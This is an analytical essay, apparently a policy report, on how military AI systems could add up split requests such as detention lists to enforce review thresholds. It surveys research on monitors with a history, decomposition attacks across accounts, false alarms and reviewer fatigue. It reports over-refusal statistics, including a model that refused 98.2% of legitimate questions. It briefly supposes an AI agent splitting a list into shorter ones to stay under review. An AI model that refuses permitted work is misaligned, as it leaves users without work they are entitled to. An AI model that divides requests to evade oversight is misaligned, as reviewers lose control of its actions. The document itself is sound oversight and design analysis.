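Deliberate splitting is better documented in ordinary military buying. US agencies let staff make small purchases with a government charge card and very little paperwork. Above the micro-purchase threshold, which rose from $10,000 to $15,000 in October 2025, buyers generally have to follow stricter rules, such as seeking competing offers. A further threshold for larger purchases rose from $250,000 to $350,000 at the same time.

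The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, has long prohibited buyers from breaking a larger requirement into several purchases merely to stay under one of these limits. The word "merely" makes the test depend on purpose, as with structuring. The word "requirement" lets auditors add together purchases that meet the same need. If an office needs 40 chairs at $600 each and buys 20 on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, each purchase costs $12,000, but both are part of a single $24,000 requirement.

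Auditors usually start by searching the card records for purchases by the same cardholder from the same seller, on the same day or within a few days, that together exceed the limit. They may also check whether two cardholders in one office bought from the same seller. They then read the file behind each match. A single request for 40 chairs, or a single price quote, covering several purchases is strong evidence of a split. If a base bought $9,000 of plumbing parts on Monday and another $9,000 on Tuesday because a second pipe had burst, the purchases met separate requirements and were not a split.

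GAO used this kind of search when it audited Navy and Army purchase cards in 2001 and 2002, and found that cardholders had split purchases to get around the limit, then $2,500. The stakes were much lower than in an arms sale, and many of the cardholders may have just wanted to avoid a slow purchasing office. But the audits show that people inside a military organisation will split requests to avoid a review, even when all they personally gain is time.

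Auditors can establish whether staff kept requests below a review threshold more easily than a bank can establish whether a customer split up a cash deposit. Staff usually write down what they need before they buy it, while bank customers don't tell the bank how much cash they have at home.

### Thresholds that depend on quantity or category

All the limits described so far depend at least partly on quantity. Whether a review threshold is set in dollars, missiles or expected deaths, adding up the parts can reveal that a request was split.

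Casualty limits are the most serious example. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. If a planner expected an attack on a compound to kill 40, he could in principle have proposed two strikes on different buildings, each expected to kill 20. An aggregation rule would have counted the two strikes as one attack. But expected deaths have to be estimated, unlike cash, so the planner could also have stayed under the limit by lowering his estimate for the whole compound to 25. An aggregation rule would not have caught that.

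Other reviews depend on what a thing is or does. The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It exempts some kinds, including certain systems that defend a base or ship against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision.

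Whether this review applies depends on a weapon's autonomy, not on its cost or the number of weapons. One cheap drone that chooses its own human targets needs the review. A set of 1,000 expensive missiles that strike only the targets an operator has selected does not, even when the missiles are counted together, because they are still not autonomous weapons.

Someone who wanted to avoid the review would more likely change how the system is described. A developer could say that an operator selects the targets, even if the operator only approves whatever the software suggests. The developer could also build the drone, the target-recognition software and the link between them as separate projects, none of which looks like an autonomous weapon on its own. The reviewer would then have to work out what the parts would do together, which she can't do by adding numbers.

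Many rules depend on both the amount and the category. The dollar threshold for notifying Congress of an arms sale, for example, varies with the type of equipment. A $40 million sale to Saudi Arabia requires notice if it consists of major defense equipment but not if it consists of ordinary spare parts. An official who wanted to avoid notifying Congress could therefore misclassify the goods instead of splitting the sale.

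### Ordinary reasons for dividing military work

Military organisations routinely divide their work. A headquarters has separate staff for intelligence, operations and supplies, so one planned operation produces separate requests about the enemy, the route and the fuel. Buyers also have good reasons to divide work. US policy encourages agencies to avoid combining contracts unnecessarily, so that small firms can compete.

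Secrecy often requires dividing up work, because people with access to classified information are supposed to see only what they need for their own part. In the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, women at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, adjusted the dials of machines that enriched uranium without knowing what the machines were for. An inspector who saw only their instructions would have seen small, harmless-looking tasks, even though the tasks were part of a large, dangerous project. The project's leaders divided the work this way to keep the secret from enemies and from most of their own workers.

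Splitting is therefore weaker evidence of evasion in an armed force than at a bank. It is also harder to investigate by questioning the people involved. The owner of the furniture shop knows where his cash came from, so he can explain why he made four deposits in a week. A junior analyst with one piece of a secret plan may not know what it is for, and the officer who does know may not be allowed to tell the reviewer.

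## How could a military AI system add up related requests?

The system could record every request, remove duplicates, and total the rest across everyone working for the same commander or on the same operation. A large request would then need review even if it arrived in small parts. Deciding what to count is harder than adding it up, and so is protecting the record from spies and from the officers whose requests it contains. Neither the Pentagon nor the companies that supply its AI appear to have published such a rule.

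### Military AI in late 2026

The US Department of Defense, rebranded the Department of War by President Trump, gives its staff commercial AI models through a portal called GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that Google's Gemini was the portal's first model and that ChatGPT and Grok joined it on August 31, 2026. These versions may handle sensitive but not classified information. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quoted an official as saying that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day. A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a higher figure.

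Other models run on classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that will supply them: SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the maker of Grok), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover "lawful operational use", and the department chose several suppliers to avoid depending on one.

Neither group includes Anthropic. The company wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use its model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems. A federal district judge ruled against the Pentagon in August 2026, but a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals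 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The limits that suppliers have published include little about quantity. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's contract forbids the military to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans, so that limit depends on purpose, as the offence of structuring does. The company's own rule against *mass* surveillance also depends on quantity. A request about one person can never break it, so anyone enforcing it has to add requests together.

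A supplier can add up related requests only if it can see them. OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud and runs its own safety software, including classifiers that check for forbidden uses. It also has employees with security clearances working alongside the government. It could therefore probably count requests across users, but it does not mention doing so. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it could neither see nor shut down its model once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). A company in that position could not count requests. It isn't publicly clear how much Google can see on classified networks.

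Most other details are secret. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages of contract paperwork, many heavily redacted, that Biddle's publication obtained through a lawsuit. In a July letter to the defense secretary, US Senator Warren (2026) complained that his department had given Congress and the public no meaningful details of its safeguards. The Pentagon may therefore already be adding up requests on a classified network without outsiders knowing.

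### Four lists of 15 names

Suppose an army lets its staff use an AI system to search intelligence files and draw up lists of people to detain. A list of up to 20 people can go straight to the patrols, but a military lawyer must first review any request that names more than 20. Three staff accounts submit four lists of 15 names in two days:

| List | Account | Submitted | Names | Already on an earlier list | Different people so far |
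|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Monday morning | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | B | Monday afternoon | 15 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | A | Tuesday morning | 15 | 4 | 38 |
| 4 | C | Tuesday afternoon | 15 | 5 | 48 |

No list needs review on its own, but together the lists name 48 people. If the army added up related requests, the lawyer would get involved at the second list, which brings the total to 27.

The staff may have divided the names to avoid the lawyer, or because each patrol covers one neighbourhood. An AI agent, a program that carries out a job in many steps by itself, might also have split the list into four because short lists were quicker to process. The lawyer should see all 48 names in each case, so the army can apply the rule without establishing why anyone split the list, just as a bank files a CTR whatever the customer's reasons.

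### What to count

A bank can add up cash deposits because they are all in dollars, but requests to an AI system have no common unit. One officer may ask the system to translate a letter, another to locate a telephone and a third to produce a detention list. The army has to choose which requests matter and what they have in common before it can add them up.

For detention lists, the obvious unit to count is a person. The system should count the people named in its answers as well as those named in the requests, because an officer who asks who attended a funeral may get 200 names without having named anyone.

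It should also count people rather than entries. If L₁ to L₄ are the four lists, |L| means the number of names in a list, and ∪ means combining lists while keeping each name once, then:

entries = |L₁| + |L₂| + |L₃| + |L₄| = 60

people = |L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ L₃ ∪ L₄| = 48

Both totals are above 20 here, but the difference sometimes matters. Suppose an officer submits 15 names, notices a spelling mistake and submits the corrected list an hour later. That makes 30 entries but only 15 people, so the lawyer has no reason to review them.

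To remove duplicates, the system has to decide which entries refer to the same person, using the kind of record matching that banks use. It should count doubtful matches as different people, because wrongly merging two people is worse than counting one person twice. If the lists named 22 people and the program merged two pairs of cousins with similar names, the total would fall to 20 and nobody would review them. Failing to recognise two spellings of one man's name would at worst cause an unnecessary review.

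The army will want to review other kinds of request too, such as those to track telephones or propose air strikes. It could give each kind a weight. If locating a person counts as 1 point, detaining someone counts as 5, and anything above 100 points needs review, then detaining more than 20 people still needs review. So does locating 48 people and detaining 11 of them, which scores 48 + 55 = 103. But it is hard to justify counting detention five times as much as location, and an officer could keep disputing the weights. Separate totals for each kind of request are easier to explain, and banks do something similar when they total cash coming in and cash going out separately. However, with separate totals the army would miss some operations that mix different kinds of request.

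A system could also add up suspicion scores. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that gives every request a suspicion score between 0 and 1, then adds up the highest scores among related requests. This works for requests of any kind. But an AI model estimates the scores, and it could give low scores to four routine-looking lists of 15 names.

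Some harms can't be judged by counting. Detaining one judge may do more damage than detaining 40 suspected looters. For these cases the army would need a category threshold, like the one for autonomous weapons, so that any request to detain a judge, journalist or legislator went to the lawyer. Counting also doesn't help when each request supplies a different part of something harmful, as when a developer splits the work on an autonomous weapon into several projects.

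### How long to keep counting

The simplest aggregation window is a calendar day. If the system combined all three accounts, it would count 27 people on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and the lawyer would review both days' lists. But if the staff submitted one list a day for four days, no day's total would exceed 15. Armies also work at night, and the system would count lists submitted at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. separately because they fall on different days.

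A rolling seven-day window would catch the second list whether it arrived on Monday afternoon or later in the week. It would still miss a planner who submitted one list of 15 people every seven days, which could add up to 780 in a year.

The army could instead count everyone named during an operation, however long it lasted. This would catch a planner who spread requests out over time, but it would soon catch everyone else too. A unit that detained five people a week, with no intent to avoid review, would pass 20 in the fifth week, and every request after that would need review. The army could solve this by restarting the count after each review. The unit's lawyer would then look at its detentions about ten times a year, which seems reasonable.

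Someone must also decide where one operation ends and the next begins. If the commander decides, he can start a new operation whenever the total nears 20, much as a country can open a second arms sale instead of adding to the first. A rule with both a rolling window and an operation total would be harder to evade, because starting a new operation would not reset the seven-day count.

Timing matters more here than in banking. A bank has 15 days to file a CTR, and the report is just as useful after the deposit has happened. But the lawyer is supposed to review detentions before patrols carry them out. When the second list arrives on Monday afternoon, patrols may already have detained the 15 people on the first.

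The army could hold every list for a day in case another followed, but some suspects would escape. It would probably do better to let the first list through, stop the second, and give the lawyer all 27 names to review and the authority to order releases. That works for detentions because the army can undo them, at least partly. It would not work for air strikes, where the army would have to either wait or set the threshold so low that the first request mattered little.

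### Whose requests to combine

The army can combine requests by the account, unit, commander, target or operation they share. The table applies each choice to the two days of lists. In this example, accounts A and B belong to one unit and C to another, all three are under the same colonel, and 30 of the 48 people live in one village.

| Requests combined by | Highest total in two days | What this can miss |
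|---|---|---|
| Account | 26 (account A) | Colleagues who share the work |
| Unit | 38 (accounts A and B) | Help from another unit |
| Commander | 48 | Lists drawn up for a different commander |
| Target's village | 30 | People who live elsewhere |
| Operation | 48 | Lists filed under another operation |

Every choice in the table would lead to a review in this example, but the lawyer would not always see all 48 names. Adding up requests by account is the weakest choice, because if a fourth colleague had submitted list 3, no account would have exceeded 15.

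Combining requests by target is useful because it doesn't depend on who sent them. This way, the army would notice if ten units under different commanders were all detaining people from the same village. The 12 repeated names also suggest that the lists are connected, because three officers working separately would be unlikely to pick so many of the same people. But the officers may all have been working from the same list of wanted men.

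Armies have much better information for linking related requests than banks have for linking transactions. US military staff generally log in with a smart card issued to one person, and personnel records show that person's unit and commander. The army therefore already knows when three officers report to the same colonel, while a bank has to guess whether ten customers are working together.

AI agents complicate this because, if each one counted as a separate user, an officer could submit lists through several agents and stay below 20 with each. The War Department says its personnel deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil in five months. One possible solution is to follow the CTR rule, under which banks combine transactions made "by or on behalf of" the same person. An agent's requests should likewise count toward the person it works for.

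Secrecy brings back some of the problems that banks have. Harper reported that the Pentagon plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programs, which are compartments for especially sensitive work that even people with top-secret clearance need separate permission to enter. If account C's list were inside such a program, a counter on the secret network would stop at 38 and the one inside the program would reach only 15.

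Using several suppliers can have the same effect. If account A used Gemini, B used ChatGPT and C used Grok, Google would see 26 people, and OpenAI and xAI would see 15 each. This gap is easier to close, because the army can count requests in its own portal before they reach any company's model. Like the payment system operator in BIS's Hertha experiment, the army would see everything that passed through its system, but unlike the operator, it could also look up each user's unit.

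Adding up requests is harder when they are held in separate secret compartments. Armed forces generally let information move from a less secret network to a more secret one, but rarely in the other direction. The total would therefore have to be kept on the most secret network involved, and the lawyer who received the alert would need access to it. An army with only a few lawyers with that access might have to choose between slow reviews and incomplete totals.

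### Do monitors with a history catch more?

People have persuaded AI systems to help with harmful tasks by splitting the tasks into parts that look harmless. AI companies therefore use monitors, programs that read requests or answers and flag suspicious ones. Most monitors judge one conversation at a time, but some keep a history. Brown and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against thirty targets around the world. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

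*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured how much it helps a monitor to see the earlier messages in a conversation. The tests used artificial conversations in which a user split a harmful task into three to thirteen requests, along with harmless conversations for comparison. With each monitor's false positive rate capped at 10%, one that read only the AI's latest message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, while one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%.

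These two monitors also differed in what they judged. The one with the history judged what the user seemed to be trying to do, while the other judged the AI's latest action. A third monitor read the whole conversation but judged only the latest action, and it caught 94%, so the history seems to explain most of the improvement.

The monitors were much worse at timing. The researchers wanted the first flag to come after the AI had started doing something harmful but before it finished the task. The monitor that caught 96% of the harmful conversations did this in only 17% of them, and the monitor with the best timing did it in 50%. Most of the other first flags came too early. For an army that wants a lawyer to review a set of lists, an early alert is much better than a late one. But a monitor that blocked requests automatically would often interrupt people before anything harmful had happened.

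The monitors also flagged many conversations in which the AI had refused to help. The army would have to decide whether a list that the AI refused to draw up should count toward the 20. It should probably record the request, since it may help explain later ones, but leave it out of the total, since it leads to no detentions.

Brown and colleagues tested the harder case of a task divided among several accounts. Their monitor works in four steps:

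1. An ordinary monitor gives the new request a suspicion score, using only the current conversation.
2. The software converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It compares these numbers with groups of earlier conversations from all users and adds the new one to the closest group. If none is close enough, it starts a new group.
4. If the request is suspicious enough, or if enough suspicion has built up in the group, an AI model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to allow the request.

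The last step is slow, but the software rarely runs it, so about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay. The researchers hid harmful campaigns, each a set of related conversations, among ordinary conversations and compared their monitor with one that checked each conversation separately.

| Ordinary conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Ordinary conversations wrongly refused |
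|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | With history | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | With history | 66% | 1.5% |

Giving the monitor a history helped modestly. The researchers counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any one of its requests, so even the simpler monitor had several chances to catch each campaign. The advantage looks larger in a result where ordinary conversations outnumbered campaigns 100 to 1. To catch 85% of the campaigns, the monitor with a history wrongly refused 4.3% of ordinary conversations, while the simpler monitor wrongly refused 9%.

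Both monitors caught fewer campaigns when there was more ordinary traffic. On a real military network, harmful campaigns would presumably be much rarer than one conversation in 100. GenAI.mil's users wrote tens of millions of prompts in its first five months, many of them for office work, so the monitors would probably do worse on such a network than the rates in the table.

Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor. They found, among other weaknesses, that ambiguous conversations stayed in its memory too long and caused false positives. The researchers responded by removing duplicates and using only the most suspicious conversations in each group as evidence. An army counting names would face the same two problems, since old and repeated entries both inflate a total.

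Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a monitor with a history of requests also needs a reliable way to link identities that belong to the same user. Without one, it will either miss divided tasks or block too many innocent users. This is a serious problem for a public chatbot, where anyone can open another account, but it should be less serious for an army, whose staff cannot easily obtain a second smart card.

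None of these studies used military requests, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how often an army would catch divided detention lists. They do suggest using different tools for different harms. A simple count is enough to show that lists of 15 and 12 people total 27, and it is easier to explain than an AI model's judgment to the officer whose list it delays. A monitor that groups requests by meaning would be more useful for harms that can't be counted.

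### Keeping the record

The system needs a log to add up the four lists. The entry for list 1 would include the account, the officer the account was acting for, the time, the operation, the 15 people and what happened to the request. The log can't be limited to suspicious requests, because a single list of 15 names isn't suspicious.

The army must keep each entry for at least as long as the aggregation window. With a seven-day window it could delete the names after a week, but a total for the whole operation might require keeping them for years. A long record would also help investigators find someone who had been submitting one list a week. But the army would then be keeping the names of people it had wrongly suspected, and a later officer might treat an old entry as evidence against them.

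Few people need to read the log. Software can calculate the total without showing anyone the names, and the lawyer needs to see them only after an alert. Inspectors should be able to check the log from time to time, and the system should record everyone who looks at it. The officers who submit requests should not be able to change or delete entries.

The log also records what soldiers ask. Pramod and colleagues point out that a monitor is a form of surveillance over its users. People use GenAI.mil for things like travel forms, and some may ask it about their health or how to complain about a superior. The army doesn't need to keep such questions to count detentions, so it could limit the log to the kinds of request that have a review threshold.

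The greatest danger may be theft, because the log that makes a review work properly might also be one of the army's most sensitive files. A spy who obtained list 1 would learn 15 names, but one who obtained the log would learn the names of everyone the army planned to detain, which officers had asked for them, and perhaps where the next operation would take place. US classification rules address this problem by letting officials classify a collection of facts even when the individual facts are not secret.

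The system could reduce the danger by replacing each name with a code computed with a secret key. The same name always produces the same code, so the system could still remove exact duplicates and count people without storing their names. A program in a secret compartment could also release its codes to a central counter without releasing its lists of names.

However, the codes match only if the names are spelled identically. "Mohammed" and "Muhammad" produce completely different codes, so 48 people might look like 55. Identity numbers would work better where the army has them. Someone who steals the key could also uncover the names by calculating the code for every name in a telephone directory and looking for matches.

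### When the rule-maker makes the requests

The comparison with banking is weakest on who is in charge. Congress and Treasury write the cash rules, banks apply them, and customers can't raise the $10,000 threshold. An armed force, however, may write the review rule, submit the requests and employ the reviewer.

This matters because the Pentagon has negotiated with suppliers over their models' refusals and safety settings. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that a contract document included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract did not include it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. Axios' *Congress stalls on military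 AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

The Pentagon has good reason to want fewer refusals, since a model that won't discuss weapons is of little use to an army. There is also a strong argument that a private company should not decide which lawful operations go ahead. The Pentagon's contract with Google denies the company "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

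But the AI only sends the four lists to the army's own lawyer, so it doesn't have to refuse anything and no company gets a veto. The more serious objection is that the army could raise the threshold from 20 to 50 the night before an operation. To prevent this, legislators could set the number themselves, as Congress does for arms sales, or require the army to tell them before changing it.

The lawyer's position is harder to protect. Suppose the colonel told his three officers to keep their lists short. They may not have known why, so asking them their purpose would reveal little. The system adds up the lists anyway and sends an alert to the lawyer, who also works for the colonel. US law forbids anyone in the Department of Defense to interfere with military lawyers' independent advice to commanders. But a commander can usually reject that advice, and a lawyer may worry about what he will write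 in her next performance report.

The army could send the alert to a lawyer at a higher headquarters instead, with a copy to the inspector general. It could also prevent the colonel from changing the threshold or the labels that assign requests to an operation. These safeguards would work fairly well against a colonel, less well against a general, and hardly at all against the defense secretary, because every reviewer in the department ultimately works for him. Similarly, an alert to the secretary of state would not have affected the small arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because he already knew about them.

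A check on the defense secretary has to come from outside the department. A supplier could provide one if, like OpenAI, it runs its own safety software and has staff with security clearances who can see what is happening. But its main remedy would be to end the contract, and it would risk losing other government work, as Anthropic did when it insisted on its limits. Congress has more power because it controls the department's budget. It could require regular reports on how many people the department's AI systems listed for detention and how many of those names a lawyer reviewed. The department could produce these reports only if its systems kept count.

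## How many false alarms would that raise, and what should follow one?

A busy headquarters would probably get dozens of false alarms a week, nearly all of them about people who weren't trying to avoid review. An army can tolerate that if an alert only sends the combined request to the person who would have reviewed it as a single request, but not if every alert stops an operation or accuses somebody.

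### Two thousand groups a week

Suppose an army's AI system links requests into 2,000 groups a week, and in two of those groups somebody has deliberately kept each request below the review threshold. The army's rule catches 80% of these groups and wrongly flags 3% of the others. On average, it raises 1.6 correct alerts and about 60 false ones a week, so about 2.6% of its alerts are correct. If each alert takes two hours to review, reviewing them all takes about 123 hours a week, which is full-time work for three people.

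The numbers are invented, but most alerts would be false because deliberate splitting is rare, as it is at a bank. If the army could cut the share of innocent groups it flags to 0.5% and still catch 80% of the splits, it would get about 12 alerts a week, 14% of them correct, and reviewers would need only 23 hours to check them.

The army can also change the aggregation window or how broadly it links requests. The table shows some plausible effects, starting from a seven-day window that combines requests made for the same commander.

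| Rule | Groups a week | Splits caught | Innocent groups flagged | Alerts | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days, same commander | 2,000 | 80% | 3% | 62 | 2.6% | 123 |
| One day, same commander | 2,000 | 40% | 0.5% | 11 | 7% | 22 |
| 30 days, same commander | 2,000 | 90% | 10% | 202 | 0.9% | 403 |
| Seven days, same account | 4,000 | 40% | 0.5% | 21 | 4% | 42 |
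| Seven days, same division | 500 | 95% | 30% | 151 | 1.3% | 303 |

A 30-day window would catch one more split every five weeks than a seven-day window, but it would add 280 hours of review every week, or 1,400 hours for each extra split. Linking everyone in a division would take about 600 hours for each extra split, and in practice more, because a bigger group takes longer to review.

Better software would help with some of these false alarms, but not with innocent groups that look exactly like guilty ones. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a paper about people who use many accounts to copy an AI model's abilities, gives a limit for such cases. If an innocent look-alike appears in a share π of weeks, and the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most a share α of weeks, then:

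chance of detection ≤ α ÷ π

The monitor can't distinguish real cases from look-alikes, so it must flag both equally often. If look-alikes appear in half of all weeks and the army accepts false alarms in 5% of weeks, the monitor will detect a real case at most 10% of the time. When real cases and look-alikes differ a little, watching for longer helps, because the evidence builds up from week to week.

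In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), the main method for finding accounts under common control picked out none of the independent users in 2,000 trials. The researchers expect false links to come instead from accounts that really do share something, such as a team's login or a reseller. In each of three hours of real traffic, they found one suspicious group of 12 to 56 accounts and couldn't tell whether it was harmless. An army would have the same trouble with a planning staff who all worked through one shared AI tool.

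### What error rates do researchers accept?

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on how common splitting is, so a figure measured in one setting can be misleading in another. If researchers tested the army's rule on data in which half the groups were deliberate splits, its precision would be 96%. Its F1, a common score that combines precision with the share of cases caught, would be 0.87. In the army, the same rule would have an F1 of 0.05.

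For this reason, Pramod and colleagues compared monitors under their 10% cap on false positives instead of using F1. An army can also multiply a fixed rate by its own traffic to estimate how much work to expect. At 10%, the army with 2,000 groups would get about 200 false alarms a week.

Researchers accept a much lower rate of false alarms when an alert blocks a request. Sun and colleagues allowed their monitors to block only 1% of harmless requests that resembled part of an attack, and 0.5% of ordinary traffic. They warned that where requests can't be reliably linked, stronger blocking also blocks more legitimate users.

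The rates on live systems are lower still. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The software flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous version. In one design, a first check that used little computing power flagged about 10% of traffic, far too much to refuse, but it only passed those exchanges to a more careful second check.

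A second check can also discard correct alerts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software on a user's computer. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, though the test included only 52 dangerous actions.

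A low average false-alarm rate can hide a high rate for specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's weapons filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of general chemistry questions but 26% of expert-level ones. An army could average 0.5% because it almost never flagged people booking travel, yet wrongly flag a quarter of the requests from its targeting staff. The army should therefore measure the rate separately for each kind of work.

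### Five responses to an alert

An alert doesn't have to stop anything. The table lists five responses, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | One more sensitive record to protect | Inspectors can't later work out what happened |
| Ask the requester for the wider purpose | A few minutes and some irritation | Nobody has to give an explanation that others could check |
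| Send the combined request to review | Hours of a reviewer's time, and distrust if it happens often | The operation goes ahead without the review it needed |
| Pause until somebody decides | A suspect escapes, or troops wait for information under fire | The army does something it can't undo |
| Refuse | The unit loses a lawful operation and learns to avoid the system | The system helps with something forbidden |

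Asking the officer is probably the most useful response for the effort it takes. The officer may explain in one sentence that two groups of requests belong to different operations, and the reviewer can check this against the orders. The IRS would have avoided much of the harm in its structuring seizures by asking before it took the money. When secrecy prevents the officer from answering, the reviewer can ask a superior with the right clearance.

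A pause makes sense when the action is irreversible and can wait. Refusal is the wrong response when a request crosses a review threshold, because a large request is normally lawful once somebody has reviewed it. The army should keep refusal for things its rules forbid in any quantity.

AI companies already vary their responses in this way. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks the user to confirm actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

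The evidence conflicts on how often refusals obstruct military work. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 221 legitimate questions written by US Army veterans, and one model refused 98.2% of them. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models, and had asked the veterans for questions that a model might treat as unsafe. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) put 519 multiple-choice questions about military law and ethics to 21 models, and none refused more than 1.7%. The researchers had screened out violent wording, which would have made refusals less likely. The few refusals tended to involve serious matters, such as when troops may engage a target and how they must treat detainees.

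Frustrated users find ways around a check. EdgeRunner altered one of its own models to refuse less, which raised the share of the veterans' questions it answered from 3% to 69.5%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission prompts. An officer who can't change the software might go back to a spreadsheet, which would leave the army with no record to add up.

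An alarm about an AI agent needs a different response from an alarm about a person. When Claude Code's automatic check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false alarm usually requires only one retry. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. However, an agent told that its list is too long might submit two shorter ones. An army should send the combined request straight to a person and tell the agent not to divide it.

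### Reviewing the total or proving evasion

The army could require review whenever related requests together exceed the threshold, whatever the motive, much as banks file CTRs. Or it could act only after finding that somebody split a request to avoid review, as courts do in structuring cases.

This choice changes which alerts count as false alarms, even though the software and the alerts stay the same. Suppose that 45 of the 60 innocent groups flagged each week exceed the threshold, while the other 15 result from wrong links or duplicate entries. Under the rule about totals, the 45 are correct alerts, because those requests need review even though nobody did anything wrong. Precision is then about 76%, compared with 2.6% under the rule about evasion.

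An AI system could apply the rule about totals using the log, a way to link requests and a number to compare with the threshold. A reviewer can check each of these. The officer doesn't have to defend his motives, so the alert should cause less resentment.

People should investigate suspected evasion. Software can collect useful facts, such as an earlier draft that contained the whole request, or a sudden change in the size of requests after a reviewer turned one down. But those facts may have an innocent explanation, and an officer who could lose his career should be able to give it to a person before anyone decides. The inquiry must also cover whoever gave the orders.

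The army still needs a ban on evasion, even if it seldom uses it. Under the aggregation rule alone, an officer who is caught splitting a request faces only the review he would have had anyway. If the rule misses 20% of splits, he loses nothing by trying every time. The ban also covers requests he spaces out to avoid the aggregation window. But the army should open an inquiry only when it has evidence beyond the total, which would spare most of the people behind the 62 weekly alerts from an inquiry.

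### Tired reviewers

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer recognises a correct alert. Anthropic tested something similar by paying 1,053 people to do coding work and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% blocked it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the study to justify replacing the prompts with its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less reason to be careful, because they weren't working on their own projects. The decline during a session is still a bad sign for any army that plans to send its reviewers a long stream of alerts.

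Reviewers may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved, which the researchers couldn't measure.

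People are also more likely to miss targets when they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the army's reviewers missed 30% of the correct alerts, the share of deliberate splits they stopped would fall from 80% to 56%.

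An army can therefore become less safe by raising more alerts. Suppose a rule catches 80% of splits, but reviewers who get 62 alerts a week recognise only half of the correct ones. The army then stops 80% × 50% = 40% of splits. If a rule that raises fewer alerts catches only 60% of splits, but reviewers recognise 80% of the correct alerts, the army stops 48%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a model of a tiring reviewer. It didn't study real people, so it can't show how many alerts are too many for an army.

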